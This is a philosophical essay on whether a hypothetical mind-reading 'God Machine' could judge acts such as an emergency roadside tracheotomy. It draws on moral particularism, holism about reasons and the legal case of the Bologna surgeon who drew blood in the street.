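The God Machine's greatest advantage is the number of minds it reads. Suppose a man is choking in a restaurant and, after several attempts to clear his throat fail, another diner reaches for a steak knife. The machine knows that the diner wants to help the man breathe. It also reads the choking man's panic, his wife's memory of seeing him swallow a large piece of meat, a waiter's observation that his lips are turning blue, and an ambulance dispatcher's knowledge that the nearest crew is twenty minutes away. The machine is therefore better informed than anyone in the restaurant. Much of the context that Harris says it could not reach is in people's minds.

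The machine would still have to decide whose beliefs are correct. If the wife thinks her husband is having a heart attack and the waiter thinks he is choking, reading their minds reveals what each believes but not who is right. It could compare what each of them saw, and neither could lie to it. The comparison would be easier if it also monitored perceptions, since the waiter might see the man's lips change colour without forming any belief about it.

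Some facts are in nobody's mind. Suppose the meat has slipped further down the windpipe than anyone realises, below the place where the diner is about to cut, so the cut will be useless. In another restaurant everything is the same except the meat is higher up, and the same cut will save the man's life. Until somebody cuts, everyone in the two restaurants could have the same thoughts and sensations. The machine would have to treat the two cases alike, and it would be wrong about one of them.

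This is a counterexample to the claim that reading all minds is enough, because the machine misjudges whether the cut will help. It does not confuse a murder with a rescue, since the diner is trying to save the man in both restaurants. If the operation fails, the diner has made a terrible mistake, but he is not a murderer.

Two acts can match in every mind even though only one is a murder, if their outcomes differ. Two women each stir what they believe is arsenic into their husbands' tea. One packet contains sugar by mistake, and nobody knows. Only one husband dies, so only one woman commits murder. This supports Harris's claim that mental states do not determine whether an act is a murder. But it is not much of a problem for the God Machine, which would stop both women because both intend to kill. Most people would think it was right to stop them both.

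Unnoticed facts are a bigger problem if the machine must also prevent unintended wrongs, such as the nurse's mistake with the syringe, because those wrongs involve no bad intention for it to detect.

A fact-knowing controller would have none of these difficulties, because it knows where the meat is and what is in each packet. Harris's argument therefore does not apply to it, and still less to an omniscient God. Wittgenstein's remark does not extend the argument to either of them, because the God in it looks only into our minds. But even if the facts determine the verdict, some of them might be knowable only to the agent.

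### Seeing an intention from the inside

Harris raises this possibility by asking what an intention looks like from the inside when somebody sees it from the outside. The classic treatment of this kind of question is Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" Bats navigate by echolocation, and a scientist could learn everything about their brains and behaviour without learning what echolocation is like for a bat. Nagel argued that every experience essentially involves a particular point of view, whereas an objective description tries to leave all points of view behind.

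By definition, a fact-knowing controller knows any facts there are about experience. But if only the person who has an experience can know what it is like, a controller could meet that definition only by being everyone at once.

Zagzebski, in *Omnisubjectivity*, argues that an omniscient God would have to know such things and that nothing obviously prevents it. She borrows an example from John Perry. A shopper trailing sugar from a torn bag in her trolley sees a woman in a mirror making a mess. She then realises that she is that woman, and stops to clean up. Zagzebski leaves open whether the shopper has learned a new fact or knows the same fact in a new way, but she insists that something in the shopper's mind has changed and that an omniscient being must understand what it is.

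She proposes that God understands it by something like perfect empathy. When you empathise with a friend whose mother has died, you take up her point of view and feel something like her grief, but you know that your feeling is a copy of hers. God would have a complete and accurate copy of every conscious state of every creature, and would always know that it was a copy. Zagzebski calls this property omnisubjectivity. God would not have to share anyone's decisions, because, she suggests, a copied choice is not itself a choice, although a copied emotion is still an emotion. God could therefore know what it is like to decide to cut a man's throat without deciding to do it.

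One objection is that some conscious states may be impossible to share. If a woman's experience of red always includes an awareness that she herself is seeing it, nobody else can have that experience. Zagzebski replies that God's copy could include a copy of the woman's awareness of herself. That may be enough for God to understand her, though on this account God's state is not exactly the same as hers.

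Patrick Grim objects that when the shopper thinks "I made a mess", she knows something nobody else can know, because anyone else who thought the same words would be thinking about themselves. Zagzebski answers that a God who knows that this woman made a mess and perfectly empathises with her misses nothing that matters. She admits her answer will not satisfy people who define omniscience as knowing every true proposition.

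*On Omnisubjectivity* raises a more basic objection. If subjective states do not reduce to objective ones, a perfect first-person grasp of all of them seems impossible, like changing the past, and even God cannot have an impossible property. The paper also distinguishes knowing every first-person proposition from taking up every first-person perspective, and neither implies the other. God might therefore know that the diner would truthfully say "I am trying to save him", and know it as the diner does, without seeing the restaurant through the diner's eyes.

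Hasker (2025), in *Omnisubjectivity*, finds it surprising that anyone should propose an attribute unknown to the Fathers of the early Church as essential to an orthodox Christian view of God. This is a reason to doubt that the idea is traditional, but not that it is possible. Zagzebski has since gone further and concluded that God is a co-subject of every conscious state she has. She describes this as a form of panentheism, the view that the world is in some sense within God. If the same is true of everybody, God is also a co-subject of a murderer's hatred. I suspect that many believers will find this harder to accept than the idea that God has a very good copy of that hatred.

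A controller does not need to resolve any of this to judge the diner. Suppose Zagzebski is wrong and no outsider can know exactly how it feels to cut into a stranger's throat to save him. The controller could still know that the diner wants the man to breathe, that he believes nothing else will work, and that he would drop the knife if the man coughed up the meat. That is enough to distinguish him from a murderer. The verdict would be the same whether he felt calm or sick with fear. Feelings could even mislead the controller, since a motorist might hate the passenger he is operating on and still be doing his best to save him.

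Experience matters more on the victim's side. The God Machine's threshold concerns damage to the interests of sentient beings, and torture is so bad partly because of how it feels. A controller that had never felt pain could learn that people in pain scream and would give almost anything to make it stop, but it might not understand what is so terrible about pain. It could probably still rank most human injuries correctly by finding out what people would give up to avoid them. This would be much harder with animals, which are also sentient, because the God Machine reads only human minds and animals can't say which of two injuries they would prefer.

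## Holism about reasons and whether morality can be written as rules

A controller that knows what everyone in the restaurant is thinking and where the meat is must still use these facts to judge the diner with the steak knife. The simplest method would be to give each feature of an act a fixed weight and add them up. Harris's surgical examples make this method look hopeless, because cutting someone's throat is usually about as bad as an act can be, but is occasionally what a decent person would do.

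Holism about reasons is the view that a feature which counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. Atomism is the opposing view that a feature which is a reason counts the same way wherever it occurs. Harris thinks that context is almost everything, but what he says about good deeds is weaker than holism, and an atomist could agree with it.

### Better deeds and reasons that change direction

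As Harris (2013), in *What it is to be Good*, points out, doing a good deed may mean not doing a better one, so even a deed that seems good in itself may not be good all things considered. He borrows a line from *Julius Caesar*, in which Brutus says that good reasons must give way to better ones. (Brutus is overruling Cassius, who has good reasons for not marching to Philippi. They march, lose the battle and die, so it helps to be right about which reasons are better.)

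One of Harris's examples is the Derbyshire village of Eyam, which the plague reached in 1665. The villagers agreed to stay to avoid spreading the disease, and more than 260 of about 350 died. A father who slipped away with his healthy children might have saved them, but he might also have carried the plague to the next village. If he ought to have stayed, it was because the danger to everybody else outweighed his children's safety, which still counted in favour of leaving.

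Harris's other example has the same structure. In November 1940 an intercepted signal supposedly gave Churchill at least five hours' warning that the Luftwaffe would bomb Coventry. Evacuating the city would have saved lives, but it might have shown the Germans that Britain was reading their codes. Most historians now doubt that Churchill knew the target, but the example doesn't depend on whether he did.

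An atomist can accept all this, because a reason can be outweighed without losing any of its force. Holists believe that in a different context the same consideration can have no force at all, or can count in favor of the opposite action.

The best-known holist is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Normally, if something looks red to you, that is a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. Then the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe that it is blue. Dancy insists that you then have no reason at all to believe it is red, not even a weak one that the drug outweighs. Reasons for action can also reverse. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but if the law wrongly interferes in private life,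 that fact may be a reason to do it in protest.

To avoid the mistake Harris describes, a controller has to know what else the agent could do and what would happen if the agent did it. A controller that knows all the facts knows this, but Dancy's point is about how it should use the facts.

### What each fact does in a tracheotomy

Dancy distinguishes several ways in which a fact can bear on an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates them with a joke, which may be worth making because it is funny, but perhaps not if it is also offensive. They apply just as well to the motorist at the roadside:

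- The passenger is suffocating. This is a favouring reason, because it counts in favour of cutting.
- The blockage is above the place where the motorist can cut. This is an enabler. It isn't a reason to cut anybody's throat, but if the blockage were lower down, the passenger's suffocation would be no reason to make this cut.
- The passenger decided years ago to refuse any such operation. This is a disabler, or so a holist might say, because it stops his suffocation from being a reason to cut.
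- No ambulance can arrive for forty minutes. This is an intensifier, which makes his suffocation a stronger reason to cut now.
- The passenger can still draw a little air. This is an attenuator, which makes his suffocation a weaker reason to cut now.

The third item is controversial, because someone might reply that the passenger's suffocation is still a reason to cut and that his refusal merely outweighs it. One way to decide between these descriptions is to ask whether the reason still has some force afterwards. If you promised to help a friend move house and could not, you still owe an apology, which suggests that the promise still counted. A motorist who respects the refusal and watches the passenger die will probably feel terrible, but that may be because he had a reason to cut and did not act on it, or only because a man has died in front of him. His feelings therefore do not settle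 which description is right, though he should not cut on either one.

### Why separate factors may not add up

Long before Dancy, G. E. Moore used the term "organic whole" in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for something whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. One of his examples is punishment. A crime is bad and so is the criminal's pain, but Moore thought the two together might be less bad than the crime alone.

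A tracheotomy is partly similar. A blocked windpipe and a hole in the neck are both bad, but somebody with a blocked windpipe is usually better off with the hole. The cases differ because Moore was writing about what is good in itself, and the hole is good only for what it does. Moore was also not a holist in Dancy's sense. He thought that each part keeps its own value wherever it occurs, so the criminal's pain is just as bad in prison as anywhere else, even though the value of the whole doesn't equal the sum of the values of its parts.

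Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) criticises a common way of testing whether a factor matters morally. Philosophers often imagine two cases that differ only in that factor, and if both acts seem equally bad, they conclude that the factor has no moral importance anywhere. Kagan objected that this assumes each factor adds its own separate amount to the moral status of an act. If factors combine in some other way, for instance by multiplying, a pair of cases shows only what effect the factor has when combined with the other factors in those cases.

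Harris's argument survives this criticism because it needs only one pair of acts that differ morally even though everyone's mental states are the same in both. But the criticism would be a problem for a controller that tried to learn the weight of each factor from such pairs.

### One cut with opposite effects

Suppose that the motorist's cut has the following effects on the passenger's chance of survival. The figures are invented.

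| Windpipe | Survival if he does not cut | Survival if he cuts | Effect of cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 5 per cent | 60 per cent | up 55 points |
| Clear | 100 per cent | 70 per cent | down 30 points |

A controller that gives "cuts the throat" a fixed weight *w* cannot get both rows right, because the first row requires *w* = 55 and the second requires *w* = −30.

Giving the blockage a weight of its own does not help. When nobody cuts, a blockage lowers the chance of survival by 95 points, and when the windpipe is clear, a cut lowers it by 30. If the two effects simply added up, a passenger with both would have a chance of 100 − 95 − 30 = −25 per cent, whereas the table gives him 60. Write *B* = 1 if the windpipe is blocked and 0 if it is clear, and *C* = 1 if the motorist cuts and 0 if he does not. The chance of survival *S*, in per cent, is then

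*S* = 100 − 95*B* − 30*C* + 85*BC*.

The 85 points in the last term appear only when both the blockage and the cut are present, so they belong to neither alone. Kagan had this kind of interaction in mind.

Nevertheless, the rule "cut only if the windpipe is blocked" fits both rows. A controller that followed it would allow the first cut and stop the second, provided it knew whether the windpipe was blocked. A mind-reading controller couldn't apply the rule reliably when everybody is wrong about the windpipe. The same feature can therefore count for an act in one case and against it in another, even when a very short rule covers all the cases.

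Particularism is the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general moral principles, and particularists have usually argued for it from holism. The tracheotomy example suggests two replies to this argument. One is that the basic reason never switched between counting for an act and counting against it. The other is that reasons do switch in this way, but may do so according to rules.

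### Whether the basic reason changes

An atomist can say that the real reason is the effect on the passenger's chance of survival, not that the act "cuts the throat". Cutting raises that chance in the first row, which favours cutting, and lowers it in the second, which favours not cutting. Raising the chance of survival therefore counts in favour of an act in both rows.

Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, replies in this way, objecting that Dancy's examples are all of non-ultimate reasons. The same objection applies to the drug example, because the ultimate reason may be that things which look a certain way to someone in your condition are probably blue. W. D. Ross had already drawn a similar distinction between basic duties and the duties that derive from them. Dancy illustrates this by saying that he may have a duty to go to London to see his son Hugh, but only because he has promised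 to. On another day he might have no duty to go, though he would still have the duty to keep promises.

Dancy replies by looking for exceptions among the supposedly basic reasons. It is considerate to wipe the sweat from someone's brow, but if he is sweating because he is torturing another person, the considerateness does not seem to count in favour of wiping it. Survival may have a similar exception. Suppose a prison doctor revives a prisoner so that his torturers can continue. The prisoner is now more likely to live until morning, but it is hard to see how that counts in favour of what the doctor did.

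The atomist can retreat again and say that what matters is a life worth living, not survival. Dancy can then look for an exception, though he has not always found a convincing one. Crisp suggests that if an act causes suffering to a non-rational being, that is always a reason against it. A vet who sets a dog's broken leg may have to hurt it, and is right to, but the pain still counts against the operation, which is why she uses an anaesthetic if she has one.

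Even if Crisp is right about the dog, Dancy can still be right, because he allows that some reasons might never vary. He denies that moral thought depends on having such reasons, so an atomist who wants to refute him has to explain why it must.

Atomists can also make the reason longer. Perhaps the motorist's reason for cutting is that the passenger is suffocating, the blockage is high enough, he has not refused and no ambulance is near. This package might always count in favour of cutting. Dancy answers that the package guarantees that there is a reason somewhere inside it, but is not itself a reason. The fact that the passenger has not refused a tracheotomy does not count in favour of giving him one, since hardly anybody has refused one. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* also notes that such a large package may seldom occur twice, and that it becomes doubtful whether people ever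 act for reasons of this kind. The motorist is probably thinking about the man's breathing and not about all the conditions that make it relevant.

Whether atomism or holism is correct matters little for the controller's purposes. An atomist controller and a holist controller could both allow the cut when the passenger's windpipe is blocked and stop it when the windpipe is clear. They would disagree about which fact to call the reason, but the outcome for the passenger would be the same.

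### Rules with the context built in

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend moral principles differently. They argue that even if holism is true, it does not support particularism, because the enablers and disablers may follow regular patterns. If they do, a principle can mention them, as "cut only if the windpipe is blocked" does. McKeever and Ridge give the example of Kant who, as they read him, thought that making somebody happy counts in an act's favour when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. That makes Kant a holist about happiness, even though he believed firmly in moral principles.

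Dancy answered that holism would still make any such principles "cosmic accidents". If nothing in the nature of a reason requires it to behave consistently, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for all reasons to fit a pattern that we could write down. McKeever and Ridge replied that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same thing as being a pleasure without malice, then whether a pleasure counted for or against something would depend on whether it was malicious, and this would be no accident because it would follow from what goodness is.

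The tracheotomy rule is clearly not an accident, because a hole below a blockage lets air in, whereas a hole in a healthy windpipe only does damage. But this explanation comes from physiology, and it explains as much as it does because survival is all that counts in the example. It is much less obvious what would explain a regular pattern in how a patient's refusal affects a rescuer's reasons. Dancy's reply is therefore weak against the simple rule, but somewhat stronger against the idea that all of morality must have rules like it.

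Selim Berker has turned the argument against the particularists. As *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* explains, they typically hold that reasons change with the context and that no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict. Berker asks what it then means to say that a fact counts in favour of an act. In the survival table the phrase has a definite meaning, because each fact has a role in a formula that gives the answer. Without a formula, "counts in favour" may be a metaphor that nobody can explain. If Berker is right, particularists must either stop talking about reasons in this way or accept some exceptionless principles.

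None of this shows that morality can be put into rules. McKeever and Ridge call their own position "generalism as a regulative ideal", according to a review of their book *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A regulative ideal is something to aim at, whether or not anyone ever reaches it.

The aim might be distant because exceptions to a rule can need exceptions of their own. "Cut only if the windpipe is blocked" needs an exception for when an ambulance is about to arrive, and another for when the passenger has refused the operation. But perhaps the refusal should not count if his nephew, who will inherit the house, bullied him into signing it, unless he has since come to think better of the nephew and still means what he signed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that exceptions to principles are common, that exceptions to exceptions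 are not unusual, and that this is the main motive for particularism.

Morality is codifiable if a finite set of rules gives the right verdict in every case. The rules can include a long list of exceptions as long as the list is finite, but particularists think it never ends.

### McDowell on going on without a formula

The classic argument that morality cannot be written as rules comes from McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell follows Aristotle in thinking that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He argues that if you tried to write down everything you believe about how people should act, then however careful you were, cases would turn up in which applying your own rules mechanically struck you as wrong. He thinks this would happen because no formula could ever have captured your view, not because you had changed your mind.

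McDowell calls it a prejudice to think, as many people will, that moral judgement must follow a formula or else be a matter of whim. He attacks it with an example from Wittgenstein. You tell someone to add 2, and he writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then 1004, 1008. He thinks he is carrying on in the same way, and everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both your understanding of the instruction and his.

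You are still quite sure that the next person you ask will write 1002, and McDowell thinks you are right to be. Your confidence comes from belonging to a community whose members find the same things similar. You haven't found a mechanism in the person's mind that guarantees the answer, because you have only seen a finite stretch of his behaviour. If even adding 2 depends on this shared sense of what counts as the same, we can't object to moral judgement on the grounds that it does too.

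McDowell's alternative to following a formula is a trained ability to notice what matters. A kind person on her way to a party learns that a friend is in trouble and could do with comforting, so she misses the party. Either the party or her friend's trouble could have moved her to act, but she saw the trouble as what mattered. She could not have ranked parties and friends in advance for every situation, and on McDowell's view she did not weigh them either. For someone with the relevant virtue, the competing considerations are silenced, which means that in that situation they are not reasons at all. If the motorist at the roadside is such a person, the meeting he is about to miss will not strike him as even a small reason to drive on.

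This is a convincing account of how good people often decide, but it does not follow that no set of rules would match their decisions. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* points out that native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting any rule, yet grammar may still have rules. The argument about adding 2 also cannot establish that ethics is uncodifiable, because adding 2 has a formula. It removes a reason for insisting that there must be a moral formula. McDowell bases the further claim that there is none on how implausible such a formula seems to an unprejudiced eye, and on the experience of trying to write one.

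### Whether wrong acts have anything in common

Particularists often express the same idea by saying that morality is shapeless. Wrong acts include some killings, some lies and some failures to turn up, and according to the shapelessness thesis they share no non-moral property that makes them a group. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains why anyone who thinks morality is uncodifiable has to accept this. If, say, all right acts and no others maximised happiness, we could write a rule connecting the two, and morality would be codifiable.

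Graham Oddie also connects shapelessness with holism, according to Stockholm University's abstract of his talk. He constructs a model in which values are radically holistic, and extreme shapelessness follows. This is compatible with what McKeever and Ridge say, because moderate holism, like that of the survival table, leaves a shape that anyone can see. Oddie adds that what particularists mean by codifiability is harder to pin down.

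Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, think there must be a shape. They begin with how our verdicts change as we learn more. You learn that somebody broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then you hear that she had to break it to save a life, and you change your mind. Finally, you learn that many more people died as a result, and you return to your first judgement. You based each judgement on a plain description of what happened.

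Tsu describes one argument from Jackson and his colleagues about how people learn moral words. Children see only a limited number of acts that adults call wrong, yet they go on to apply the word to acts that nobody has shown them. Jackson and his colleagues think the best explanation is that wrong acts have something in common, which the children have learned to recognize. If wrong acts had nothing in common, no number of examples would enable anyone to identify a new one.

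A particularist may reply with Wittgenstein's remarks on games. Chess resembles draughts, and draughts resembles some other game in a different respect. No property is common to all games, yet we still learn the word "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that the games still have a pattern. If the first and second games share property *F*₁, the second and third share *F*₂, and the third and fourth share *F*₃, then all four have the property of being *F*₁ or *F*₂ or *F*₃.

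Tsu defends them against the charge that this is a trick because any collection of things has something in common if "being one of these" counts. Unlike a list of past games, a list of the properties that make things games would help you identify the next one. The question is whether such a list of properties exists and is finite.

Particularists have several answers to the argument from learning. Jay Garfield, as Tsu reports, argues that children have limited minds, so any pattern they learn must be fairly short and clear. Someone should then have been able to state the pattern by now, but nobody has stated a convincing one even for games. Jackson and his colleagues could reply that people often learn patterns they cannot put into words, as children do with grammar. Tsu thinks they would then have to explain how anyone learns a pattern so complicated that no one can express it.

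McDowell had anticipated this exchange. He finds it remarkable that a child who has seen a few examples goes on correctly to new ones, but thinks it would be no less remarkable if the child had guessed a universal formula from those examples without being able to say what it is. He prefers to say that human beings are alike enough for a little teaching to change what they notice. Dancy compares moral learning with learning the word "and". Somebody who knew only that it joins two statements would be puzzled by "two and two make four", or by a parent who finds a child downstairs at midnight and says, "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers know a range of uses for "and", and Dancy doubts that they have a common core.

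The argument from learning shows that if people can apply "wrong" to new cases and largely agree, the cases they usually meet must have enough of a pattern for human beings to pick up. To refute the claim that morality is uncodifiable, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to show that a finite pattern covers every possible case, including those over which competent speakers disagree however long they argue. That is a much stronger claim, and how people learn words does not establish it.

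Particularists and their opponents both accept that acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. Moral verdicts therefore follow a pattern in the trivial sense that an endless table could list every possible situation in full detail with the correct verdict beside it. Both sides generally agree that such a table would not be a moral principle, because most of the detail would be irrelevant and the table would not explain why any act was wrong.

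Moral words may be shapeless, meaning that no description in other terms captures exactly what they apply to. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* argues that general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain why evaluative words seem shapeless. If so, moral words may not be unusual, and their shapelessness is no special reason to give up on moral knowledge.

### What a judge without rules could know

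Suppose the particularists are right and no finite set of rules gives the correct verdict in every case. Write *V(c)* for the correct verdict in a case *c*, assuming that there is one. Uncodifiability then means:

There is no finite rule *R* such that, for every case *c*, *R* gives *V(c)*.

If no single rule works for all cases, it does not follow that there is a case *c* whose verdict nobody can know. Somebody might still be able to get each case right by looking at it.

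Mathematics has a close parallel in endless sequences of coin tosses. Finite rules can be put in a numbered list, for instance by length and then alphabetically, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that endless sequences of heads and tails cannot all be put in one. There are therefore sequences that no finite rule generates. An observer who saw every toss would still know how each one had landed, without needing a rule.

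A controller that judges case by case would be in a similar position. It could look at this passenger, this windpipe and this ambulance, and decide whether this cut was right. People draw on general experience partly because they can't take in everything at once. Dancy thinks earlier cases are useful because they suggest which features to look out for, although they never prove that those features matter in the present case. A fact-knowing controller would need such reminders less, since it would already know every fact about the case.

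Particularism therefore does little to support the claim that not even God could judge emergency surgery. Particularists generally believe that people have moral knowledge, and McDowell describes the virtuous person as somebody who reliably gets things right without a code. If God could not have moral knowledge without a code, a kind person could not have it either.

Richard Holton has proposed an intermediate view on which every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains all moral truths. A human being could never learn infinitely many principles, though an omniscient God would presumably know them.

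A controller would do at least as well if morality is codifiable. Some philosophers distinguish the principle that explains why acts are right from the principles people should use when deciding. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is useless as advice. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, say the same about "do whatever has the best results", because nobody can work out all the results in time. A controller that knew all the facts could work them out, so it could use the principle directly. Harris recommends calculating as many consequences as time allows and suggests that most of us are consequentialists for practical purposes. If that is the right way to judge acts, the controller would be much better at it than we are.

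Unlike God, the God Machine is a computer with a finite program, which looks very much like a finite set of rules. If morality cannot be codified, the machine seems bound to get some possible case wrong. But it has to judge only the acts that people are about to commit, and there will be finitely many of those if human history ends. Human brains are also finite. If a brain can judge well without anybody being able to state the principles it follows, being finite does not prevent a machine from doing the same, particularly one that Savulescu and Persson describe as teaching itself.

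A more serious worry comes from McDowell, who thinks that people go on in the same way because they share feelings, interests and a sense of what is outrageous. A machine that shared none of this might learn from the same examples and then continue differently, like the man who wrote 1004. The God Machine could try to correct this by reading the minds of people with good judgement and predicting what they would say about each new case, but it would need a way to tell who those people were. And if the kindest and most experienced doctors were all wrong about something, a machine that only predicted their opinions would be wrong too.

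## Rules, exceptions and the surgeon in the street

A law of medieval Bologna supposedly imposed the severest punishment on anyone who drew blood in the streets. One day a man fell down in a fit, and a surgeon opened one of his veins, a common treatment at the time. The surgeon had drawn blood in the street, but few people today would think he deserved the punishment.

The case resembles Harris's amateur at the roadside, and lawyers have discussed it for at least five hundred years. Courts constantly apply general rules to acts that the rules do not quite fit, and a controller would have the same problem. It could follow the rule regardless, make exceptions, or judge each act separately without rules.

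### From Bologna to a Kentucky steamboat

Law and Religion Forum's *Blood in Bologna* (2013) traces the story to Nicholas Everhard's 1516 digest of legal arguments. Everhard argued that punishing the healer would be "absurd and inhuman". It is unclear whether the law or the surgeon ever existed, and a law professor may have made up the whole case.

Samuel von Pufendorf, a German jurist, retold the story in 1672 and added that the statute required people to take its words exactly, without any interpretation. This makes the surgeon much harder to defend, because the statute forbids his lawyer from arguing that the lawmakers meant something narrower. Pufendorf nevertheless used the case to show that readers should depart from the ordinary meaning of a law when it would have absurd results. If he was right, lawmakers cannot rule out exceptions just by forbidding interpretation.

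William Blackstone borrowed the example for his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, published in the 1760s. He thought judges should look for what the lawmaker wanted, and listed five signs of it: the words, their context, the subject matter, the effects of a reading, and the reason for the law. He used the surgeon to illustrate effects, writing that when the literal meaning would be very absurd, "we must a little deviate" from it.

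Blackstone illustrates the reason for a law with a case from an ancient handbook of rhetoric. Under a law of the sea, anyone who abandoned a ship in a storm lost all property in it, and the ship and cargo went to those who stayed. During one storm, everybody fled except a passenger who was too ill to leave. The ship happened to reach port, and he claimed it. Blackstone reports that all the learned opposed his claim, because the law was meant to reward people who risked their lives to save a ship, which he had not done. The exception worked against the passenger, whereas the surgeon needed one to escape punishment.

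A century later, the surgeon's case helped a sheriff in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Kirby* (1868). In February 1867, Sheriff Kirby of Gallatin County, Kentucky, had boarded the steamboat General Buell and arrested a mail carrier named Farris, whom a grand jury had indicted for murder. Federal prosecutors charged Kirby and his helpers under an 1825 law against knowingly and wilfully obstructing the mail. Justice Field wrote that judges should always presume that the legislature intended exceptions that would avoid injustice, oppression or absurdity. He cited the surgeon in Bologna and a prisoner who breaks out of a burning prison and should not hang "because he would not stay to be burnt".

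Field also argued that the law applied only to people who intended to delay the mail, but that courts would treat anyone who delayed it by an unlawful act as having intended to, even if he was mainly after something else. Suppose a kidnapper had dragged Farris off the same boat for ransom. Neither the kidnapper nor Kirby would have cared about the letters, and both could have foreseen the delay. Field's rule separates them because Kirby was making a lawful arrest on a warrant. This argument is more awkward for a mind-reading controller because it would have to look beyond what each man wanted, though it could learn about the warrant from the judge who issued it.

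The surgeon's case may also have been harder than Blackstone and Field assumed. Law and Religion Forum points out that many people in the Middle Ages regarded bloodshed as polluting even when well meant. Church law often let priests practise as physicians but not as surgeons, because shedding blood would defile them. The Talmud records a similar debate about whether a son may remove a thorn from his father's flesh, given the prohibition on striking a parent. Most rabbis allowed it, but some objected.

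Whether punishing the surgeon is absurd therefore depends on what the law was for. If the lawmakers wanted to stop fights, he is not their target, but if they wanted to keep blood off the streets, he did what they were trying to prevent. A controller that knew everything about the surgeon, his patient and the vein would still have to find out the law's purpose to apply the law sensibly.

### How far judges may depart from the words

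Field also thought that an occasional delay to the mail was a much smaller inconvenience than giving mail carriers immunity from arrest for serious crimes. Prakash (2026), in *The Inconvenience Doctrine*, shows that such arguments from consequences were common in the eighteenth century. By the century's end, he writes, interpreters first considered the words together with the context, subject matter and spirit of the law. They used consequences to decide what the law meant only if its meaning was still uncertain.

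Prakash suspects that, in practice, some interpreters noticed the bad consequences first and only afterwards found the law unclear. Something similar could have happened in Bologna, since the words "drew blood" seem clear.

Modern American judges are more reluctant to admit that consequences influence them, but they have kept an exception for absurd results. Manning (2003) explains in *The Absurdity Doctrine* that this exception assumes that lawmakers have limited foresight, resources and time, so their general language will sometimes have results they did not anticipate. A lawmaker with unlimited foresight would have foreseen the surgeon, so if she made no exception for him, a court would have to conclude that she wanted to punish him.

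Law & Liberty's *Mike Ramsey on Scalia and the Absurdity Rule* quotes Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner's warning that making exceptions to correct absurd results can be a slippery slope, on which judges end up revising texts to make them more reasonable by their own standards. Staszewski (2006), in *Avoiding Absurdity*, rejects Manning's criticism of the doctrine and argues that it promotes fairness and equal treatment. The surgeon's case supports Staszewski's argument, because a court that gave him the same sentence as a man who had stabbed someone would treat two very different people alike.

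### Plato's doctor and Aristotle's lead ruler

In the *Statesman* (294–297), Plato asked the more radical question of why a ruler who knew what was best would have laws at all. The main speaker, a visitor from Elea, compares law to a stubborn and ignorant man who lets nobody disobey his orders or ask a question, even if something better has turned up. He argues that people and their actions differ too much, and human affairs change too often, for any simple rule to be best for everyone.

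The visitor thinks that even a wise ruler needs laws. A trainer with a large class sets everybody the same exercises because he can't design a programme for each body. Similarly, no ruler could sit beside every citizen throughout his life and tell him exactly what to do. A ruler who could do this would hardly restrict himself by writing laws. The God Machine is close to being that ruler, because it watches everyone all the time, although it does not tell them what to do.

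Plato's best-known comparison in this passage is with a doctor who goes abroad and leaves written orders for his patients. He comes home earlier than expected and finds that a change in the weather has made a different treatment better. It would be ridiculous for him to insist on the old orders just because he had written them down, since they were a substitute for his judgement only while he was away.

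The visitor adds that if a doctor forces a patient to accept a better treatment than the written one, nobody should call this a medical mistake. Most doctors today would agree but would still object to the force.

Plato's argument also works only if the doctor knows medicine. If an impostor took over the practice, the patients would be safer following the written instructions. The visitor accepts this, and recommends that cities without a wise ruler obey their laws strictly.

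Aristotle took a more moderate position in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (V.10). He argued that law has to be general, but on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. He attributed this to the nature of human conduct, not to a fault in the law or the lawmaker. Equity, in his sense, means correcting the law where its generality leads to error. The judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been present, and as he would have legislated if he had known of the case. Aristotle compared such a decision to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

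Plato's doctor changes his own orders because he knows better, whereas Aristotle's judge corrects the law on the lawmaker's behalf. The God Machine could read the lawmaker's mind, which would help with the judge's task if the lawmaker had thought about surgeons. If he had not, the machine would have to predict what he would have said, and if an assembly had passed the law, its members might all have said different things.

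Blackstone disliked a similar practice in Rome, where officials sent doubtful cases to the emperor and treated his answers as law. He thought this was endless and left great room for partiality. He approved of equity only in moderation, and defined it in the words of the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. He wrote that law without equity is hard and disagreeable, but that equity without law would be worse, because it would make every judge a legislator and produce almost as many rules as there are differences between human minds.

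### Rules that catch too much and too little

Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, gave the standard modern account of this problem in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). One of his examples is a restaurant owner who bans dogs because they often annoy customers. The ban also keeps out dogs that would lie quietly under the table, and it lets in people who annoy the other customers more than a dog would.

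A rule is over-inclusive if its wording covers acts that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, like bringing in the quiet dog. It is under-inclusive if its wording leaves out acts that its purpose does give a reason to forbid, like shouting into a telephone. A rule can easily be both. If the law of Bologna was meant to prevent violence, it was over-inclusive because it covered the surgeon, and under-inclusive because it didn't cover a strangler, who draws no blood, or a man who stabbed his brother in the kitchen.

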